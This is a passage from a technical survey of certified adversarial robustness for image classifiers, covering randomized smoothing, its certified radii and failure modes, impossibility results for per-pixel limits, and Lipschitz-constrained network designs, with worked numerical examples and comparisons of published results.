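The more directions a bar is narrow in, the wider it can be and still disappear under smoothing. With 20 narrow directions, smoothing removes any bar that extends less than about 2.1σ to either side. With only one, the limit is 0.67σ. A bar that extends σ to either side in a single narrow direction therefore survives, but its tip moves from σ to 1.62σ.

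Many small errors can also add up. A thousand narrow bars pointing in different directions would together contain at most 7.7% of noisy copies, which would reduce the certified radius from 3.8σ to about 1.4σ.

Smoothing doesn't move a flat boundary. The cloud of noisy copies is symmetrical around the original input, so more than half of it always lies on the same side of the boundary as that input. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a two-class linear classifier, the smoothed classifier is identical to the base classifier at every noise level, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

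In the two-pixel example, the image (0.6, 0.5) is 0.06 from the boundary. With σ = 0.03, 2.3% of noisy copies cross the boundary, and the certified radius is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. With σ = 0.06, 15.9% cross it, and the radius is 0.06 × 1, again 0.06. Stronger noise increases σ, but it also shrinks the majority, which lowers the second factor by just enough to keep the radius the same.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one. This describes the narrow bar well, but not a flat boundary, because almost all of the noise is parallel to the plane and doesn't affect the vote.

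The certified radius for two classes is also the flat limit that Ford and colleagues compared with attacks on real networks. For most images, the nearest error they found was close to that limit, so smoothing the same network with the same noise would guarantee roughly the distance the attack had already measured. Smoothing would help more with an error region like the "indri" one near their panda picture, if it really is narrow.

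### Training moves the boundary

Smoothed classifiers still resist much larger changes than ordinary networks do. Cohen and colleagues attacked undefended networks of the same design as their base classifiers, and the networks' accuracy under attack was well below what smoothing could guarantee. The improvement comes largely from the base classifier's training.

We can't simply smooth an ordinary network with strong noise. Noisy images look so different from natural ones that we have no reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to label them correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy copies, with the same σ they used for the vote. They show that minimizing the usual loss on noisy copies approximately maximizes the probability that the base classifier labels such copies correctly. This probability must be high for the certified radius to be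 large.

This training can move even a flat boundary. Suppose a boundary is 0.1 from a training image and the noise has σ = 0.5. About 42% of noisy copies fall on the wrong side, and each one adds to the loss. To reduce that share to 1%, training has to push the boundary out to 1.16 from the image. The vote can then certify that distance, which comes from the training rather than the vote.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noise hardly helped their digit classifier, but they tested it against much larger changes, with an ℓ2 length at least 28 times the standard deviation σ of the noise. Cohen and colleagues certified radii of at most 3.8σ. Training on noise can therefore protect against changes about as long as σ, but not against changes about as long as the noise itself.

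Salman and colleagues added adversarial training. They looked for a change to the image that lowers the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the changed image. Attacking the base classifier directly gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because fooling it on one image is different from changing the vote.

An attack on the smoothed classifier works better if it averages the correct class's probability over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Cohen and colleagues had taken the negative logarithm for each copy first, then maximized the average of these losses, which was not effective. A few copies with extremely low probabilities can raise that average without changing the vote. Salman and colleagues averaged the probabilities first, so their attack targeted the smoothed classifier itself. With one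 noisy copy, it was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier, but it became stronger with more copies, up to about 128. They used between one and eight copies in training to save time.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead leaves an existing classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of it. The theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier. If the denoiser recovers nearly the original image, the combination should be about as accurate on noisy images as the classifier alone is on clean ones.

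Carlini and colleagues, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. Such a model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It can also clean a noisy image by starting at the step whose noise level matches σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the computation grows with the number of remaining steps, so Carlini and colleagues estimated the clean image in a single step.

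Adding a denoiser also moves the boundary, even without retraining the classifier. Suppose the classifier's boundary is close to an image in a direction in which natural images hardly vary, as proposed both by Tanay and Griffin, and by Shamir and colleagues. A good denoiser removes most of a change in that direction because it doesn't resemble anything in a natural image. The noisy input must then change much more before the cleaned image crosses the boundary. If thin spikes were the main problem, a vote with weak noise should give large gains without special training or a denoiser. The success of randomized smoothing is therefore not much evidence for the spike account.

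### Certified accuracy on real images

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Raising the noise level σ allows larger radii but reduces accuracy at small ones. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues labelled 77% of images correctly with σ = 0.25 and certified 42% at a radius of 0.5, but none at 1.0. With σ = 1, they labelled 47% correctly and certified 34% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0.

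The best noise level also varies between images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one network to choose σ for each image and another to classify it. An attacker might then change the chosen σ as well as the label. The paper proves that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant within the certified radius. To guarantee that, the method also smooths the first network, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. The proof builds on the slope limit. Earlier work had shown that proofs based on the worst-case half-space allow σ to vary only a little from image to image.

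The closest earlier method is Multiscale, by Jeong and Shin (2024), which gives each image the largest noise level σ that still yields a certificate. Sun and colleagues note that a smaller σ often gives a larger certified radius.

The table shows certified accuracy in percent. The figures for the diffusion denoiser and Multiscale come from Sun and colleagues' comparison. For the first three methods, each entry uses the best noise level for that radius, so each row combines results from several classifiers. Multiscale and Dual Randomized Smoothing each use one system for all radii.

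| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.75 | CIFAR-10, 1.25 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 43 | 32 | 17 | 49 | 19 |
| Adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) | 58 | 48 | 33 | 56 | 28 |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 57 | 38 | 20 | 64 | 24 |
| Multiscale | 39 | 28 | 16 | 56 | 25 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | 45 | 34 | 18 | 61 | 17 |

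A change of length 1 on ImageNet could alter one colour value by its full range of 255 levels, or a thousand values by 8 levels each. The certified changes are therefore small, but they include many that fool ordinary networks.

The adversarially trained classifiers from 2019 have the highest figures in the table except on ImageNet at the smaller radius, where the diffusion denoiser is better. With pre-training on ImageNet and 500,000 extra unlabelled images, Salman and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 figure at radius 0.5 to 63%. Even without extra data, their guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than the accuracy Cohen and colleagues' classifiers kept under actual attack. The comparison with later methods slightly favours the 2019 results, which use 100,000 noisy copies per image. Sun and colleagues used 10,000, and using fewer copies slightly shortens every certified radius.

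Sun and colleagues report that Dual Randomized Smoothing achieves relative gains over Multiscale of 15.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. But in their own results, the diffusion denoiser with a fixed σ of 0.5 beats Dual Randomized Smoothing at both radii and at 1.25. It also beats it on ImageNet up to a radius of 1.5. At a radius of 2, the fixed noise level certifies nothing, while Dual Randomized Smoothing certifies 17% of ImageNet images. Choosing σ for each image therefore mainly helps a single system cover a wide range of radii.

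An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, changing every entry by up to 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of at most 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images against such changes. For the more common limit of 8/255, the maximum length is 1.74, and their best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 was about 25%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) has much higher figures, including 82.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1 and 76.1% at 3. The best earlier method in the paper's comparison has 59.4% and 29.2%. These figures are not in the table because they use the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all entries, and an ℓ1 limit allows fewer changes than an ℓ2 limit of the same size. The new method adds to sampling by calculating the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the network near the image. The figures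 are only as reliable as this approximation, which could miss a thin spike close to the image. Sampled votes need no assumption about the network's shape.

### The cost of each prediction

Certifying one image with 100,100 noisy copies means running the base classifier 100,100 times. In 2019, this took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. Predicting a label without a certificate was much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. With that many copies, the classifier had an accuracy of 65% and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

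An attacker can make the classifier abstain without breaking the guarantee. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the classifier then often gives no answer.

The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on the vote share is 99.993%, so the certified radius is about 3.8σ. This is why certified accuracy drops to zero beyond a certain radius for each noise level. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same label. Around the narrow bar, about 8 copies in 100,000 would get the wrong label, so sampling would typically certify 3.5σ instead of the theoretical 3.8σ.

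Newer systems use fewer copies but larger networks. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and measured average times of 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing, 20.2 seconds for Multiscale and 22.6 seconds for their own method.

Brau and colleagues name two drawbacks of randomized smoothing, the computation it requires and a guarantee that is only probabilistic. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with exact guarantees, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more copies. But if all copies agree, reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius.

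Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. They start with standard smoothing on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 copies per image, using 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. At a small radius of 0.14, this certified the label for 70% of images, and the label was both certified and correct for 56% of all images.

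They replace the certification step with a test that runs the network only once, for example by checking whether its highest score exceeds a threshold. They use unlabelled images to set the threshold so that the test has at most a 5% chance, on average over future images, of approving a label that an attacker has changed. The test approved 56% of images and reduced the total number of runs from 2,000 to 51. If the full certificate is used whenever an image fails the test, the share rises to 72%, at an average of 829 runs. Because the 5% limit applies only on average, an approval no longer guarantees that a small change to a particular image can't alter its label.

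## Where averaging fails

A vote over noisy copies depends only on the base classifier's labels, not on whether they are correct. In the previous section, smoothing removed a flat slab of errors because slightly fewer than half of the noisy copies landed inside it. Suppose the slab is now the only place where the correct label is "cat", and the base classifier outputs "cat" there and nowhere else. The same vote would output the wrong label everywhere in the slab.

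*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Let r be the size of change that a classifier should withstand. The classifier gives one label to everything between two parallel planes r/100 apart, and the other label to everything else. With σ = r, only 0.4% of the noisy copies of an input in the middle of this band stay inside it, so the vote gives the input the other label. The vote preserves the band only if σ is below about r/135. At that noise level, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies the label only against changes smaller than 3% of r.

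Part of this problem applies to any method, not only averaging. Every input in the band is within r/200 of inputs with the other label, so no classifier that labels the band correctly can withstand changes of size r there. A classifier could still label the band correctly and leave that small share of inputs open to attack, whereas averaging with strong noise mislabels the band even when nobody attacks.

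### Correct regions that shrink or disappear

A correct region can lose the vote even when the classes are far apart. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, draw points from two discs of radius 1 in a plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with one class in each. Their base classifier outputs −1 inside the left disc and +1 everywhere else, including the empty space around both discs, so it makes no errors on the data. They show that with σ of about 1.48 or more, the smoothed classifier outputs +1 everywhere and is wrong half of the time. A σ of 0.85 is already enough, because even at the left disc's centre, fewer than half of the noisy copies stay inside the disc.

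The failure comes from the method, since the task is easy to solve robustly. A vertical line halfway between the discs classifies every point correctly and is at least 1 away from all of them, and smoothing would not move it. The two base classifiers agree on all the data and differ only in empty space, where no test images fall but many noisy copies do.

Weighting each vote by how common the data are at that point solves the two-disc problem. But Głuch and Urbanke construct another task in d dimensions where the base classifier's error rate is exponentially small in d while the weighted vote's error rate stays above a constant. This happens because a single misclassified point can make the vote wrong at exponentially many others.

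Their own repair divides the space into cells smaller than the gap between the classes. Each cell takes the label that the base classifier gives to most of the data inside it. A cell contains only one class, so its label is wrong only if the base classifier misclassifies at least half of the data in it. The overall error rate therefore at most doubles. The new classifier is robust on inputs far from a cell wall.

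Most inputs are far from a wall only if the cells are very large. Up to a constant, the gap between the classes must be d/α times the size of the change, where α is the share of inputs left too close to a wall. With α = 0.1 and CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, this factor is about 30,000. No two CIFAR-10 images are more than 55.4 apart, so the guarantee would cover changes of at most about 0.002. The guarantee improves if the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, because the surface's dimension then replaces d.

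*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) studies how smoothing shrinks decision regions of different shapes. With two classes, a ball-shaped region of radius 1 disappears when the noise reaches σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and σ = 0.141 in 50. The same calculation gives σ = 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Noise with σ = 0.25 would therefore erase any CIFAR-10 region that fits in a ball of radius 13.8, a quarter of the greatest possible distance between two images.

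They also proved that once σ reaches 0.708, no input can get a certificate for a class whose whole region lies within the range of valid pixel values. Yet Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 1 certified many images. Its decision regions must extend well beyond that range, presumably because it was trained on noisy copies of images that lie outside it.

Unbounded regions shrink too, unless they are as wide as a half-space. A cone with sides at 80 degrees to its axis looks almost flat, but in 3,072 dimensions smoothing moves its tip back by about 9.8σ. The noise moves a typical copy of the input about 55σ sideways, and the cone's radius reaches 55σ only at a depth of about 9.8σ. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that, with two classes, every cone narrower than a half-space shrinks this way, by an amount proportional to σ.

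In experiments on CIFAR-10, smoothing harmed some classes much more than others. An ordinary network's accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across the ten classes. After smoothing with σ = 0.25, its accuracy was 0% on at least eight classes and 72% on the best. Most of this drop happened because the network wasn't trained on noisy images, since a network trained with the same noise still had 55% accuracy on its worst class and 89% on its best after smoothing.

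Training on noisy images didn't close the gap. The worst and best classes had accuracies of 68% and 93% at σ = 0.12, and 21% and 73% at σ = 1. Cats had the lowest accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues explain that noise in training enlarges the more compact classes, but not by the same amount as the vote shrinks them. The accuracies alone don't prove this, because strong noise also makes cats harder to tell from dogs. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image instead of one usually narrowed the gap a little, but with 50 copies and σ = 0.5 the worst class's accuracy fell to 0%.

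As the noise level σ increases, the loss in accuracy eventually outweighs the gain in certified radius. Among correctly classified images, the average certified radius rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. But when misclassified images were counted as having a radius of zero, the average peaked at about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

### The limit for changes measured per pixel

An ℓ2 certificate of a given radius guarantees less per pixel as the image gets larger, because changing all d entries by ε gives an ℓ2 length of ε√d. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 entries, so if every entry changes by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers changes of only up to 1/388, or about 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

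Covering the common limit of 8/255 at this image size takes an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. If 99% of noisy copies get the winning label, reaching that radius requires noise with σ = 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, σ = 0.75 would be enough.

Cohen and colleagues left open whether some other kind of noise could avoid this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that no noise distribution can. To guarantee robustness to ℓ∞ changes of size ε for every base classifier, the noise must have variance at least proportional to dε² in 99% of its entries, with a constant that depends on the gap between the top two vote shares. The standard deviation therefore grows with √d, as it does for Gaussian noise, and with enough pixels the noise overwhelms the image.

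*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each entry. In that case, Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d. Mohapatra and colleagues cite a third impossibility result from the same year, by Greg Yang and colleagues.

Blum and colleagues' theorem limits the averaging method, because it requires the noise to protect every possible base classifier. A particular classifier can still be robust to ℓ∞ changes in many dimensions, such as Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for images whose right half is black or white. Other theorems do limit every classifier, but they depend on how the data are distributed.

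### Boundary volume and the islands argument

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan ask whether a computer can efficiently learn an accurate, robust classifier. They measure robustness by the boundary volume, the probability that a random input lies within distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. If the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a half-space has a boundary volume of at most about 0.8r. Boundary volume doesn't depend on the correct labels, so a classifier that gives every input the same label has a boundary volume of zero even if it is often wrong. The share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified is at most the boundary volume plus the ordinary error rate.

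Polynomial regression is a standard way to learn half-spaces and other simple shapes. It fits a polynomial to the labels and outputs one label wherever the polynomial exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier is provably accurate but may not be robust. For example, a polynomial could multiply 100 coordinates of the input together and use the sign of the product as the label. The label flips whenever one coordinate changes sign, and under Gaussian data 55% of inputs lie within 0.01 of a boundary.

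Lange and colleagues describe randomized smoothing as a way to remove tiny "islands" where the classifier's label changes. These islands resemble Szegedy and colleagues' pockets, though they may be deliberate. Lange and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose hidden backdoor lets whoever trained it control its answers with tiny changes to the input.

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives an earlier algorithm that uses this idea in its last step, the local corrector. The corrector adds Gaussian noise with σ = 10r to an input and estimates the share of noisy copies that get a different label from the input. If that share is above about 80%, the corrector treats the input as isolated and switches its label.

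The smoothing theorem shows why this works. Suppose at least 90% of an input's noisy copies share its label. Because r is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, at least 88% of the noisy copies of any point within r also have that label. The corrector therefore switches any of these points that have the other label and leaves the rest unchanged, so the whole ball of radius r around the input ends up with one label.

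A half-space has no isolated points, since at most half of any input's noisy copies cross a flat boundary. Lange and Vasilyan can therefore look for a polynomial classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best half-space, has few isolated points and rarely changes its label under noise. The corrector then changes few labels. The final error rate exceeds that of the best half-space by at most a constant times ε, and the boundary volume is at most a constant times r + ε. The running time is about d^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The proof assumes that the input distribution belongs to a family that includes the Gaussian.

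The thin band shows why this approach doesn't extend to more complicated shapes. With σ = 10r, 99.96% of an input's noisy copies leave a band of width r/100, so every input in the band is isolated. The corrector therefore erases the band and outputs the same label everywhere. If the data is Gaussian, the band contains at most 0.004r of the probability, so erasing it matters only if the permitted error is smaller than that. But a classifier can have many such bands. Weaker noise would preserve them but no longer provide a guarantee at distance r.

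### Learning distance along with the label

The 2026 algorithm handles every class of shapes whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every distance r. Lange and colleagues call K the boundary profile. K is about 0.8 for a half-space and at most 1.6 for a band. It grows no faster than √(log m) for an intersection of m half-spaces, and no faster than the fourth root of d for convex sets in d dimensions.

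Ideally, one would fit a polynomial whose values barely change within distance r of most inputs. But finding a polynomial's highest and lowest values in a ball is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected for the worst cases. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a), where the extra coordinate a represents distance.

Suppose the labels are 0 and 1. At a = 0, Q should match the classifier. When a is positive, Q should be close to 1 if any point within a of x has the label 1. When a is negative, Q should be close to 1 only if every point within |a| of x has the label 1. Increasing a therefore expands the region labelled 1, and decreasing a shrinks it. Setting a = r widens the thin band to slightly more than 2r, and setting a = −r removes it.

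The training data show only which side of the boundary each input is on, not how far away the boundary is. The algorithm makes up for this with a consistency condition on the gradient:

‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

The left side is the steepest slope of Q as the input moves, and the right side is its slope as the distance coordinate a increases. For any point y within r of x, a falls along the straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0) by at least as much as the input moves. The fall in a therefore lowers Q by at least as much as the input's movement can raise it, so Q(y, 0) is at most Q(x, r). A similar path from (x, −r) shows that Q(y, 0) is at least Q(x, −r). These two values bound the polynomial everywhere in the ball, without a search.

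The algorithm minimizes the average difference between Q(x, 0) and the training labels. It also requires the gap between Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) to be at most a constant times Kr on average. All the conditions are convex, so a computer can find the best polynomial of a given degree without getting stuck in a poor local solution.

The simplest way to turn the polynomial into a classifier is to pick a random threshold between 0 and 1 and output 1 wherever Q(x, 0) exceeds it. The label can change within r of x only if the threshold falls between the two bracketing values. The probability of this is at most the gap between them, so a small average gap gives a small average boundary volume. The full algorithm combines several thresholds, each in a different part of the input space, so that the error and the boundary volume are both small.

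Lange and colleagues couldn't show that an accurate polynomial satisfies the gradient condition exactly, so their algorithm allows a tiny average violation. It then averages Q over Gaussian noise, which makes the bracket approximately valid for all but a small share of inputs. This noise has a different purpose from the noise in randomized smoothing. Its standard deviation is proportional to ε/K, where ε is the permitted extra error, and doesn't depend on r. This averaging therefore doesn't remove a band wide enough to matter for accuracy, even if the band is much thinner than r.

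The resulting classifier has a boundary volume of at most a constant times Kr. Its error rate is at most ε above the lowest error rate of any classifier with boundary profile K, even if no such classifier fits the labels perfectly. Apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, the running time is

d^(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴)

When Kr is no larger than about ε, the first term dominates. The running time then nearly matches a lower bound for a broad class of algorithms that need only be accurate, so requiring robustness adds almost no time.

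This is still far too slow for practical use. With d = 3,072, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term alone is 3,072¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁴⁹ steps. The theorem also assumes that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which photographs don't. Lange and colleagues extend it to a wider family of distributions, but only under an additional assumption about polynomial approximation. They credit the idea of the extra coordinate to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, and take responsibility for the proofs.

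Some assumption about the data is unavoidable. If the inputs are exponentially many points, all far apart, a robust classifier could label them in any combination, so an algorithm would need exponentially many examples to learn the correct labels. Lange and colleagues also describe another 2026 result, on "testable sanitization", which repairs an existing classifier without assuming anything about the data. The repaired classifier's robustness radius is smaller than the original's by a factor of √d, and this loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the factor is 388.

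### Fitting the noise to the possible inputs

Other fixes still take a vote but change the noise. Dual Randomized Smoothing chooses σ separately for each image, which helps when regions differ in width. Another option is to discard noisy copies that could not be real inputs or that the base classifier is unsure about.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding copies can invalidate the certificate. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and 90% of the rest get the same label, that label has only 9% of all the copies. The smoothing theorem limits how fast this 9% can change as the input moves, but not how fast the 90% can change, because the share of discarded copies changes too.

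In Khilji and colleagues' simplest counterexample, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The system keeps only copies below −1, which get the label 0, and copies above 1, which get the label 1. For an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the remaining copies get the label 0. With this share, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at zero, 0.1 away. They also found label changes inside such radii for AuditVotes, a published system that filters out low-confidence copies.

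The usual formula remains valid if the set of allowed inputs is convex, like the box of valid pixel values. For any other fixed set, the certificate can use each label's share of all copies, including discarded ones. This method requires no change to the classifier and no extra runs of the network, and in the counterexample it gives a radius of exactly 0.1. When the spread of the retained copies has a known limit, a different formula can certify more. With one such filter on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of images in the style of CIFAR-10, that formula certified more images than the method using all copies.

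A filter like this can repair the two-disc example. Suppose σ = 1.48 and the system discards every copy outside the two discs. For the centre of the left disc, about 20% of all copies then vote for the left class and 0.8% for the right. The vote is correct, and the certified radius is about 1.18, while the actual distance to the new boundary is 2. But the filter requires an exact description of where the discs are, and nobody has such a description of the set of natural photographs.

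In some applications, physics determines which inputs are possible. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested models that forecast vehicles' paths, averaging the forecasts over 20 noisy copies of the input. Adding noise to a vehicle's recorded positions can produce impossibly sharp turns, so they also tried adding noise to its control inputs, such as acceleration, and recalculating the path.

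For ADAPT, one of the two models, adding noise to controls worked much better than adding it to positions on recordings from German roundabouts. Without an attack, its average forecast error was 0.54 metres with no smoothing, 1.50 with noise on positions and 0.49 with noise on controls. When an attacker could shift the recorded path by up to a metre, the errors were 0.75, 1.64 and 0.57 respectively. For the other model, Trajectron++, noise on positions worked better unless the model was also trained with noise. The errors under attack were measured for particular attacks and are not certified bounds.

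Schumann and colleagues also mention successful uses of randomized smoothing with language models. Text has no pixel values to add Gaussian noise to, so the copies must vary in another way, for example by omitting words, and the ℓ2 certificate doesn't apply. Thin correct regions are also easy to find in text, because a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If each copy omits a random 60% of the words, most copies will lack the "not", and the majority vote can be wrong about the original sentence even if the classifier labels every copy correctly as written.

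## Limits on slope: Lipschitz constants and margins

A classifier can also resist small input changes without averaging if its scores change slowly enough. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If we know this constant, a single run of the network gives a certified radius.

Without a vote, thin regions with correct labels can survive. For the thin band in the previous section, a suitable score is the distance to the nearer edge of the band, positive inside the band and negative outside. This score never changes faster than the input moves, labels every input correctly and certifies the exact distance to the boundary. The band survives, although the certified distance inside it is at most r/200.

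### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose the score function has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L. A change of length r to the input then moves the list of scores by at most L·r. To change the label, an attacker has to close the margin between the top two scores. The most efficient way is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount a. The margin then shrinks by 2a, while the list of scores moves by √2·a. The margin can therefore shrink by at most √2·L·r, and no change shorter than the following radius can alter the label:

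certified radius = margin / (√2·L)

With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.141, almost exactly the 36/255 usually used to test networks of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a change of that length could alter one colour value by 36 brightness levels, or 1,296 values by one level each. Brau and colleagues also give a version for other norms. If L is defined using the ℓ∞ norm for both the input and the scores, the factor is 2 instead of √2, because each of the two scores can change by up to L·r.

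The formula can underestimate the true distance. In the two-pixel example, the "bright" score has a slope of 5 and the "dark" score is constant, so L = 5. With a margin of 0.3, the formula certifies a radius of 0.042, although the boundary is 0.06 away. The factor of √2 allows for two scores moving in opposite directions, but here only one moves.

The certificate holds for error regions of any shape, so it excludes both thin spikes and half-spaces. The same inequality also limits the wrong label's margin inside a spike. If a spike extends w to either side, every point in it is within w of the boundary, so the margin is at most √2·L·w. When L is 1, a very narrow error region can contain only errors with very small margins.

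### Only the ratio matters

A Lipschitz constant alone gives no information about robustness. As in the two-pixel example, multiplying every score by the same number does not move any boundary. Multiplying the scores by ten makes L and all the margins ten times larger, so the certified radius does not change either.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this fact to argue that networks with a small L are not limited to simple boundaries. An ordinary feed-forward network has some finite Lipschitz constant, though its value is usually unknown. Dividing the scores by that constant produces a network with L = 1, the same labels and the same adversarial distances. They trained a network with L at most 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it fitted 99.96% of them, and fitted another to the jagged outline of a Koch snowflake. Limiting L therefore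 keeps the margins near islands and spikes small, but doesn't by itself remove the islands or spikes.

Ordinary training also makes L grow for reasons unrelated to robustness. Even after a network labels every training image correctly, larger scores reduce the cross-entropy loss. Béthune and colleagues prove that L must grow without limit as this loss approaches zero. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights, which measures how much they can stretch a vector, grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

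A comparison by Brau and colleagues shows that a margin can be misleading when the slope is unknown. At one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. At the same image, a network with L at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance. That radius corresponds to a margin of 0.34, which is 30 times smaller than the ordinary network's.

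### Why a large upper bound proves little

A simple upper bound on L is the product of the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on these constants of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product is about 793,000. With that value for L, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about 0.000009.

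They point out that a small bound guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, but a large bound doesn't prove that any exist. The bound has to be small compared with the margins, since only their ratio matters. For example, dividing AlexNet's final scores by 793,000 would reduce the bound to 1 without making the network more robust.

The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer stretches the first of two coordinates tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is exact only if each layer stretches most the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

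Béthune and colleagues note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe numerical bounds for standard pre-trained networks as "vacuous". A useful certificate therefore usually requires a network designed to provide one.

### Building networks with a constant of at most 1

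If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Dividing the matrix by this value satisfies the limit, but the matrix may then shrink vectors in most other directions. If each of ten layers halves a difference between two images, less than a thousandth of the difference reaches the scores, and the margins almost vanish. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

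Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep matrices orthogonal during training. One adds a penalty to the loss that grows as a matrix departs from orthogonality, but this enforces orthogonality only approximately. Another trains unrestricted parameters and converts them into an orthogonal matrix with a formula. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. When θ is two by two, the result is a rotation, and the difference between θ's off-diagonal entries sets the angle.

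*LipNeXt* instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation. Calculating these rotations exactly is slow, so LipNeXt approximates them with a few matrix multiplications. Small errors build up, so after each pass through the data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

The activation functions need similar care. The vectors (3, −2) and (3, −5) are 3 apart, but ReLU turns both into (3, 0). An alternative called GroupSort divides a vector's numbers into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the vector's length and, at almost every input, the size of small changes. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers and leaves the rest unchanged, which has much the same effect.

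Convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels, are harder to constrain. The LipNeXt paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

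Standard attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why early versions lost accuracy

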